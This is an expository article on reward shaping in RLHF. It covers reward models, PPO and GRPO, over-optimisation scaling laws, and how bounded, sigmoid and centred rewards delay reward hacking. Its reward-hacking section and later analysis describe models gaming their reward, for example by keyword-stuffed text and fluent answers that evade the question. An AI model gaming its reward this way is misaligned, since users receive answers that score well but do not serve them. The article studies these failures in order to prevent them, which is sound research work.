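# Reward shaping for RLHF: bounded, fast-then-slow and centred rewards as defences against reward hacking

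## How RLHF uses a reward model, and how training on it goes too far

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that this network scores highly. RLHF began with control problems and became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

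The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to learn answers that score well but serve the user badly. One family of remedies, reward shaping, leaves the reward model unchanged and applies a mathematical function to each score before the training algorithm uses it. The choice of function depends on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

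### From comparisons to a score

The RLHF pipeline starts with a pretrained model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes a sentence about the US president in 2006, then continues with fragments about treaties and calendar years. Developers fine-tune such a model on prompts paired with good answers to produce a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

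Imitation alone is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. In one example from the survey, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer.

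Developers then train the reward model on many such choices. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that produces a single number for a whole prompt and response. That number, written r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, is called the proxy reward because it stands in for true quality, which nobody observes directly.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons:

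P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotator's chosen response more likely to win, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

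The formula also puts no upper limit on the scores. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength, and the RLHF score is the logarithm of that strength, which can be any real number. The training loss keeps shrinking as the gap between a chosen and a rejected response widens, and it never reaches zero. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that the higher-scoring response wins, a gap of 5 to 99.3 per cent, and a gap of 10 to 99.995 per cent. Widening the gap from 5 to 10 therefore raises the predicted probability by less than one percentage point, but it adds five points to the reward of a language model trained on the raw score. The reward rises by the same amount when the gap widens from 0 to 5, which raises the probability from 50 to 99.3 per cent.

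Those scores are also often wrong. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that scored the wrong response higher in about 30 per cent of held-out pairs, even before any optimisation against it had begun.

### Training the policy

In the last step the language model becomes the policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, which training adjusts. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and an unchanged copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference model. The objective is to maximise

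E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The left term is the average proxy reward over prompts from a dataset and responses that the policy π writes. The right term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often writes responses that the reference model would almost never write. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0 the objective is the proxy reward alone, while a very large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

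Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, is a common way to optimize this objective. The policy writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one), but the reward model scores only the finished response, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. It does this with a critic, another network that uses the prompt and the unfinished response to predict the reward still to come. If the prediction rises from 2.0 to 2.6 over a phrase, the phrase went 0.6 better than expected, so PPO makes its tokens more likely. It makes tokens less likely when the prediction falls.

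This measure of "better than expected" is the advantage. For a single token it is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the critic's prediction, s_t the text so far, r_t any reward that arrives at that token, and γ a discount on later rewards, at or just below 1 in this setting. Most tokens bring only a small KL charge; the last one also brings the reward model's score. Implementations usually blend the values of δ from the current token onwards into one smoother estimate.

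PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. It compares each token's new probability with its probability under the previous version of the policy, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band, from 0.8 to 1.2 in the runs of Fu and colleagues. The critic is trained alongside the policy to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Because the difference is squared, one extremely high score can affect the critic much more than several ordinary ones. The critic's errors then lead to errors in the advantages, which PPO uses to update the policy.

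Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If five responses score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3, so training makes the responses scoring 4 and 5 more likely and those scoring 1 and 2 less likely. The response scoring 3 has an advantage of zero and contributes nothing to this change. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so GRPO cannot reward a good opening and penalise a bad ending in the same response, but it has no separate network whose predictions can be wrong. Lambert also notes that GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

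### Reward hacking

Either kind of training can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors without improving its answers. Fu and colleagues show two responses from Gemma2-2B, a small open Google model, after training it with PPO on raw reward scores.

In one case, the user asked for an introduction slide, an overview slide and related content for a talk on VLSI (putting very many transistors on one chip) in aerospace and defence. The policy produced strings of impressive words, including "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". The words relate loosely to chips, flight and navigation but don't form a usable sentence. Fu and colleagues classify this as stuffing a text with words that get a high score.

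In the other case, the user asked how the price of a trip to the Caribbean compares with the price of a trip to Las Vegas. The policy answered in fluent English about beaches, snorkelling, spas and horse riding, but never made the comparison. This failure is harder to catch than the obviously broken slide text because the answer is polite, detailed and on a related subject, as good answers often are. A reward model that has learned to give credit for those features may not mark it down.

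Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace such failures to the gap between the true objective and the proxy. They argue that higher-scoring answers tend to be better early in training, but that strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mainly on surface features. They link this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

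Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas a policy that hacks its reward may also score well on new prompts, because it has learned something general about the reward model. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls, so a developer can't detect it from the training score alone.

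### Measuring over-optimisation

The reference experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimisation, but human labels were too expensive for so many measurements. They instead defined true quality as the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which costs almost nothing to obtain. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was always labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

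They optimised in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both, the proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
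- PPO: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a determines the early gain, and b determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for PPO. A single value of a fitted all the PPO runs across proxy reward models of different sizes, so only b differed between small and large models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the PPO formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

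Larger policies did not over-optimise more. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, the proxies hardly beat chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores.

Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty bears most directly on shaping. When they varied the coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked much like early stopping, halting the policy somewhere along the curve without improving the curve itself. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and it remains in dispute. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Fu and colleagues got better answers when they raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1,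 but they compared runs over the same course of training rather than at the same KL distance, so early stopping would explain the improvement equally well.

Gao and colleagues also asked whether plain noise could explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, but it keeps rising however hard one selects. The gold score falls only if the errors are of another kind, such as noise with a different distribution or a proxy that fails in particular regions. Wang and colleagues' account, in which the policy drifts into text that the reward model has rarely seen, is an example of the second.

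### What later work has added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the PPO curve to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the curve had about half the error of a quadratic fit. Over-optimisation evidently occurs in these methods too.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants change with the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

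√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K the KL divergence that the policy may spend. While K is the smaller quantity, moving further from the reference model pays. Once K exceeds log M, the data cannot support more gain, and further optimisation risks chasing the proxy's errors.

To test the dependence on M, they repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain under best-of-n, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. Log M did slightly better than its square root when the labels were noisy, so for this proxy the evidence for slow logarithmic growth is stronger than the evidence for the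 square root. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. Collecting more preferences is therefore an expensive way to postpone the peak, which is one reason to look at the reward function instead.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training. They did not train a policy, and they again used a network to stand in for human judgement. Fu and colleagues did train policies on human preference data, though an outside language model judged the answers. With PPO on raw scores, Gemma2-2B began to over-optimise after roughly 10,000 steps. Its proxy reward kept rising while the judge preferred its answers less and less often. Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, showed no such decline under the same algorithm. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF. A short run without a decline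 does not refute him, but the timing and severity of the decline clearly vary between base models.

### Reward shaping, old and new

"Reward shaping" had an established meaning in reinforcement learning long before RLHF. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied how to give a learning system extra hints, for example small rewards for getting closer to the exit of a maze, without teaching it the wrong lesson. Carelessly chosen hints can make it profitable to walk in circles and collect the same bonus again and again. Their solution assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

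γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the intermediate potentials cancel out. What remains depends on where the path began and, if it ends, on the potential of its final state, which the designer sets to zero. A circular walk earns nothing extra, and the best policy with the hints is also the best policy without them. Potential-based shaping exists to speed up learning while leaving its goal alone.

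Shaping in RLHF replaces the proxy reward r with f(r) for some chosen function f. This is not generally guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and such a guarantee would make shaping of little use as a defence, because the best policy under a flawed score may be one that exploits the flaws. Lambert uses "shaped reward" to mean the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, but from here on the shaped reward is f(r), and any KL penalty is applied separately.

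Three rules for choosing f come from Fu and colleagues. The first is to centre the reward by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, because only differences between scores are meaningful. Their method, Preference as Reward, applies this rule by taking the sigmoid of the centred score. They state the other two as design principles. One is to keep the shaped reward within a fixed range, whatever the raw score. The other is to let the reward rise fast from the policy's starting point and then flatten, so that the incentive to raise the score further fades as scores reach the region where hacking is most likely.

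## What transforming the reward changes, and what it leaves alone

Replacing the proxy reward with a shaped reward can change which policy is best and how training moves towards it. The first effect can be worked out exactly, because the KL-penalised objective has a known optimum.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt and write u(y) for the shaped reward of response y. The best policy is

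π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This reweighting is known as exponential tilting.

To prove it, substitute the formula for π* into the objective, which then becomes

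E_π[u] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β · log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to build a training method that needs no separate reward model. The result predates that paper, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof as a known one.

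Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(u/β) is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight. Whether a hacked response comes to dominate the policy's outputs therefore depends on both its probability under the reference model and its score.

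Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. Ordinary responses have a starting probability of 0.90 and a centred score of 0, good ones have a probability of 0.099 and a score of 2, and hacked ones have a probability of 0.001 and a score of 8. With raw scores and β = 1, the tilt multiplies these probabilities by 1, 7.4 and 2,981 respectively. After division by Z, hacked responses have risen from 0.1 per cent of the total to 65 per cent.

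| Shaped reward | β | Ordinary | Good | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Raw score | 1 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Sigmoid | 0.19 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| Sigmoid | 0.06 | 1.5% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Sigmoid | 0.005 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

### Shifting and rescaling the score

Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change the optimal policy. The factor exp((u + c)/β) equals exp(c/β) · exp(u/β), and exp(c/β) appears in both the numerator and Z, so it cancels. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Centring a reward subtracts such a constant, so centring alone does not change the optimal policy either.

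*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment consistent with this. Training a policy for helpfulness with PPO on centred scores gave the same performance as training on raw scores. But the constant cancels only if it is subtracted last. Subtracting it before a sigmoid moves every response to a different part of the curve, which changes the optimum.

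Multiplying the reward by a positive constant a is the same as dividing β by a, since exp(a·u/β) = exp(u/(β/a)). Dividing the three example scores by 8 puts them in the range from 0 to 1. If β stays at 1, this is equivalent to making the KL penalty eight times as strong. The hack's share falls to 0.3 per cent, but the good response also stays close to its share under the reference policy, rising only from 9.9 to 12.3 per cent. If β is also lowered to 1/8, the hack's share returns to 65 per cent.

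Two runs with the same β and different reward functions may differ only in the effective strength of the penalty. Fu and colleagues list one coefficient, 0.005, for their main comparison of shaping methods. Near a centred score of zero, the sigmoid has a slope of 1/4, so it behaves like the raw score with a coefficient of 0.02. Some of the sigmoid's advantage over raw scores could come from this stronger effective penalty.

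Wang, Nagpal and colleagues avoided this problem by training with many coefficients and comparing policies at similar KL distances from the SFT model. The policies trained on log-sigmoid-centred rewards had higher win rates at every distance, as judged by two separate models. Rescaling the reward would only have moved the policies along the same curve of win rate against KL, so this is good evidence that the function's shape matters as well as its scale.

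### The order of responses stays the same

A strictly increasing function never changes which of two responses scores higher. As the KL coefficient β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy puts more weight on the highest-scoring response, and with no KL penalty it produces only that response. If that response is a hack, it will still score highest after a sigmoid, a logarithm or any other strictly increasing transformation.

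Korbak and colleagues call this concentration "distribution collapse" and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Maximising expected reward alone does not encourage variety, so the policy puts all its probability on the best response, or divides it among several if they tie. In their account, the KL penalty changes the task from finding one best answer to fitting a whole distribution.

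This argument does not apply to a hard cap, because a cap is not strictly increasing. If every score above 2 counts as 2, the good and hacked responses in the example tie. Their odds stay at 99 to 1 however small β becomes, so the hack's probability never exceeds 1 per cent. The sigmoid shrinks the hack's advantage over the good response but never removes it.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward ranks the responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that it reweights each response by its rank under the reward, raised to the power n − 1. A strictly increasing function doesn't change the ranks, so shaping a single reward this way doesn't affect which response is selected. In the example, 1,000 draws have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one hack, and if they do, the sampler selects a hack whichever such function is used. Shaping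 can matter when a developer adds two rewards together, because shaping each one first can change the order of the totals.

### Bending the curve changes what the policy will pay

A curved function can change the relative size of the gaps between scores. For any two responses a and b, the tilt multiplies the odds of a against b by exp((u(a) − u(b))/β). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example of a gap that should hardly matter, where one response beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. With a KL coefficient of 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the better response against the other by 10 if the scores are raw, and by 1.01 if they are passed through the log-sigmoid. The researchers doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If they are right, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

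The slope of the function also determines how much extra KL divergence a higher score justifies. Strengthening the tilt slightly raises the average shaped reward in proportion to the variance of u under π*, and it raises the KL divergence by that same amount divided by β. So at the optimum, one more unit of KL raises the average shaped reward by β. If the shaped reward is f(z), where z is the centred score, raising z by one point adds about f′(z) to the shaped reward, which justifies up to about f′(z)/β more units of KL.

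With raw scores and β = 1, the policy will accept up to one extra unit of KL divergence to gain a point, whether the score is 0 or 8. With a sigmoid and β = 0.19, it will accept up to 1.3 units per point near a score of 0, 0.55 near 2, and 0.002 near 8.

Using β = 0.19 with the sigmoid makes the comparison with raw scores fair, because the good response gets the same boost over the ordinary one in both cases. The sigmoid turns scores of 0, 2 and 8 into 0.500, 0.881 and 0.9997. Moving from ordinary to good therefore adds 0.381, and dividing by 0.19 gives 2, the same as under raw scores with β = 1. The hack, however, ends at 0.8 per cent instead of 65 per cent.

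A developer could not get this result by tuning β on the raw scores. In the example, no value of β lifts the good response above 26 per cent with raw scores, because a tilt strong enough to favour it favours the hack even more. With the sigmoid, the good response reaches about 92 per cent at β = 0.06.

Even at β = 0.19, the hack is eight times as common as in the reference model. Shapira and colleagues prove that any behaviour becomes more common when the average of exp(u/β) is higher among responses that show it than among those that don't. Because of the exponential, a few responses with extreme scores can dominate this average. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which weak optimisation makes a behaviour rarer and strong optimisation makes it more common. A developer who checks only the average reward of flattering answers, for example, could miss such an increase. Gans (2026)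 reaches a similar conclusion from economics in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, which treats RLHF as a tilt towards higher-reward responses that can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

The choice of curve can also be interpreted in terms of preferences. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a general objective in which the policy maximises Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty, where p is the probability that its response beats a comparison response and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the inverse sigmoid, this is ordinary RLHF, because the inverse sigmoid of a Bradley–Terry probability is a difference of raw scores. If Ψ(p) = p, this is the objective of IPO, which trains directly on comparisons. Preference as Reward also uses p as its reward, with reference responses as the comparison, so under the Bradley–Terry model it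 has the same optimum as IPO when both methods draw comparison responses from the same source. The log-sigmoid corresponds to Ψ(p) = log p, which has its own probabilistic derivation.

### With a weak penalty, the hack returns

The sigmoid's protection depends on β. At β = 0.005, the coefficient that Fu and colleagues used, the small remaining gap between the good response and the hack becomes (0.9997 − 0.8808)/0.005, or about 24. This multiplies the hack's odds relative to the good response by exp(24), which is more than 20 billion. The hack started out 99 times rarer than the good response, but it ends with practically all the probability. The two are equally likely at β of about 0.026, and the hack is more likely at any smaller β.

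A bounded reward limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, so β times its KL divergence cannot exceed its gain in reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, that gain is at most 1, so the divergence is at most 1/β. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a bound of the same form. But at β = 0.005 the bound allows a divergence of 200, and switching entirely to the hack requires only 6.9, the negative logarithm of the hack's probability under the reference model, 0.001.

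Real prompts have far more than three possible responses, and the outcome depends on the combined probability of all the hacked ones. At β = 0.005, good responses with a score of 2 stay ahead only if hacks with a score of 8 are more than 20 billion times rarer. Some hacks may be that rare, but others, such as drifting off the question in fluent English, surely are not. So with a weak KL penalty, shaping can delay a hack but does not remove it from the optimum.

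Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used stronger KL penalties. For helpfulness, their coefficients ranged from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid and from 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores, chosen to produce similar KL distances. They attribute the lower log-sigmoid values to saturation, because the policy gains little shaped reward from increasing the KL distance once a response scores well. At their weakest penalty, raising a score from 2 to 8 offsets the penalty on about 6 units of KL, compared with 24 for the sigmoid at a coefficient of 0.005. They also trained for 20,000 steps, which they judged enough for convergence. Their results are therefore better evidence about the optimum than those of Fu and colleagues, which may depend more on when training stopped.

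### The optimum and the path of training

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and they count a poor approximation as a separate failure. When the reward is flawed, however, a policy may be better for falling short of the target. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO comes close to π* only when it runs near to convergence with a sufficiently flexible model. A run that ends earlier may never learn to exploit the flaw. Shaping affects the course of training in several ways, some of which don't change the optimum.

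It changes the size of individual updates. At the start of training in the example, the average raw score is about 0.2. A sampled good response beats it by 1.8 and a sampled hack by 7.8, so a single hack pushes the policy more than four times as hard. With the sigmoid the margins are 0.34 and 0.46, and the hack pushes only about a third harder. Fu and colleagues also normalise advantages within each batch, which removes the overall scale of the rewards but keeps these proportions. (GRPO does something similar within each group of responses.)

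Later in training, when most responses are already good, the incentive to move from good to hacked responses matters more. With raw scores, that move raises the reward three times as much as the move from ordinary to good. With the sigmoid, it raises the reward less than a third as much, so the policy still has a reason to hack but a stronger one to turn ordinary responses into good ones.

The sigmoid helps the critic in a similar way. If the critic predicts the reward of an ordinary response but the response is a hack, its squared error is 64 under raw scores, compared with 4 for a good response. Under the sigmoid, the errors are 0.25 for the hack and 0.15 for the good response, so one rare response no longer dominates the critic's training. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues recorded a steadier critic loss with the sigmoid than with raw scores.

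Centring the reward can make learning more stable even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues observe that without a suitable baseline for each prompt, updates can vary so much between samples that learning becomes unstable. A critic can learn this baseline but may be hard to train, and earlier work instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found no gain from centring alone, possibly because PPO's critic already provided a baseline.

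When training stops also matters. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty does little more than early stopping, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same claim. If this is right, a developer with a weak penalty depends heavily on stopping at the right moment, and a shaped reward that slows the policy's progress towards the hack leaves more time to do so.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the sigmoid delays the onset of reward hacking and widens the window for early stopping, but has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training). That is what one would expect if shaping mainly changed the policy's path through training. The sigmoid's win rate held up throughout their longest comparison, which lasted two passes through the training prompts, but that is too short to show where the policy would eventually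 settle.

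## Centring the reward on a reference response

### An arbitrary offset for each prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, and annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can carry an arbitrary offset C(x). A reward model can therefore score typical answers to one prompt around 0 and equally good answers to another around 5, and still fit the data perfectly.

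Training does not correct the offset either. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves this for any loss that depends only on the difference between two scores. For each pair, the gradient pushes the chosen response's score up as much as it pushes the rejected one's down, so the pushes for a prompt add up to zero. The offset can still drift, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt and an update for one prompt changes the scores of others, but the loss does not pull it towards a correct value.

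One remedy is to have annotators also compare responses to different prompts, which would fix the offsets relative to one another and leave a single constant for the whole dataset. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and argue that cross-prompt comparisons can train better reward models. Centring instead works with the reward model a developer already has.

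### Why a curved reward needs a reference

Suppose the policy can make the same improvement on two prompts. On the first, an ordinary answer scores 0 and a better one scores 1. On the second, they score 5 and 6. For both prompts, the reward model gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred to the ordinary one.

With a sigmoid of the raw score, the improvement raises the reward by 0.231 on the first prompt (from 0.500 to 0.731) but by only 0.004 on the second (from 0.993 to 0.998). With β = 0.19, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer against the ordinary one by 3.4 on the first prompt and by 1.02 on the second. The second prompt therefore has almost no effect on training, because of an offset that the preference data does not determine.

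Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the offset:

(r(x, y) + C(x)) − (r(x, y_ref) + C(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

With the ordinary answer as the reference, both prompts now go from a centred score of 0 to 1, and both improvements earn 0.231.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation has this problem. With their log-sigmoid, a one-point improvement in the raw score raises the reward by 0.99 from −5 to −4, by 0.38 from 0 to 1, and by 0.004 from 5 to 6. Without centring, prompts with low offsets would therefore dominate training.

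The offset can contain some information about quality, though. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to pick the best 30 per cent of a pool of responses to many prompts. Subtracting the mean score of twelve reference responses to each prompt lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Centring moved selections away from the prompts whose responses people had rated most highly.

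That loss matters less in RLHF, where the prompt is given and the policy only has to choose between responses to it. But a centred reward measures improvement over the reference rather than quality. If the SFT model answers one prompt well and another badly, a response that beats the reference by one point gets the same reward on both. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied data selection, so their results don't show whether this harms policy training.

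### Centring a reward without bending it

Centring an otherwise unshaped reward does not change the optimal policy, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. It can help only by making training less noisy or the critic's task easier.

The effect on noise is easiest to see in REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It samples a response and changes the policy in proportion to

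(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where R is the reward, b is a baseline, and the gradient ∇ log π gives the direction that makes the response more likely. The average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero, since the probabilities always add up to 1. As Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to Basics*, subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates vary less.

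Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, one scoring 11 and the other 10, and a single parameter controls the log-odds of the first against the second. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the update is +5.5 if the policy samples the first response and −5 if it samples the second. The average is 0.25, which favours the better response, but single updates are about twenty times as large and half of them point the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 10 from the scores changes the updates to +0.5 and 0, and a baseline of 10.5 makes both +0.25. The average remains 0.25 in both cases.

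A critic also provides a baseline, but it has to learn the offset of every prompt. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes PPO's updates. If the critic predicts 0 on a prompt where responses score about 5, even a poor response scores far above the prediction, so PPO makes it more likely. Centring removes these offsets, so the critic doesn't have to learn them. The benefit may be small in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, because they start the critic from the reward model's weights, and it can probably predict some of the offsets already.

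There is also evidence that noise is not the main difficulty in RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which limits how much updates vary. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO while varying λ, the setting that trades noise against bias in the advantage estimates. Training reward was highest at λ = 1, the noisiest and least biased setting, and fell steadily as λ decreased. All these runs still had a learned baseline, so the experiment does not show that RLHF can do without one. It also measured only the proxy reward, not the quality of the answers.

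Centring an unshaped reward has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group average already removes any constant shared by all responses to a prompt. If a nonlinear function then shapes the centred reward, the reference affects GRPO too.

### Choosing the reference

The reference is usually a response from the SFT model. The policy starts from this model, so centred scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The SFT model doesn't change during RLHF, so a developer can generate and score the references once, before training, and store them.

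Using one reference response per prompt takes the least compute, but averaging over several gives a steadier reference. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the mean score of up to five responses. Fu and colleagues use ten by default, and average only after subtracting each reference reward separately and taking the sigmoid of each difference. Under the reward model, this average estimates the probability that the policy's response beats a random response from the SFT model.

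The order of averaging and applying the sigmoid matters if one reference response scores very low. Suppose nine references score 0 and the tenth scores −20. Averaging the scores first gives a reference reward of −2. Improving from an ordinary response scoring 0 to a good one scoring 2 then raises the shaped reward by only 0.101, compared with 0.381 for a reference reward of 0. Averaging the sigmoids instead gives an increase of 0.343, because the low-scoring reference affects only one of the ten terms in the average.

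A single reference has no such protection. The table shows how much reward each move adds for three reference rewards, using the earlier example in which ordinary, good and hacked responses score 0, 2 and 8.

| Reference reward | Sigmoid, ordinary to good | Sigmoid, good to hacked | Log-sigmoid, ordinary to good | Log-sigmoid, good to hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (unusually bad) | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
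| 0 (typical) | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.566 | 0.127 |
| 4 (unusually good) | 0.101 | 0.863 | 1.891 | 2.109 |

If the reference response is unusually bad, even ordinary responses score far above it. The reward is already almost flat there, so the policy gains little reward by improving on that prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues describe this as saturating too early.

An unusually good reference is more dangerous with the sigmoid than with the log-sigmoid. It puts ordinary and good responses on the flat lower end of the sigmoid and the hack beyond the steep middle. Moving from good to hacked then raises the reward more than eight times as much as moving from ordinary to good, compared with three times as much under raw scores. The log-sigmoid is nearly straight below its reference, so with a high reference it behaves mostly like raw scores.

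That makes a high reference more practical for the log-sigmoid. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on each prompt, which takes more samples to estimate than a mean. They generate 64 responses per prompt, then train one model to predict the mean score from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. Assuming the scores are normally distributed, they add about 1.04 standard deviations to the mean to get the 85th percentile. Once trained, the two models can provide a reference for a new prompt without further sampling.

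For harmlessness, they used variations of the refusal "I can't answer that" as the reference. This requires no sampling from the SFT model, and it is a sensible standard because a refusal is usually harmless enough. A refusal would be an unusually bad reference for helpfulness, because almost any attempt at an answer would beat it.

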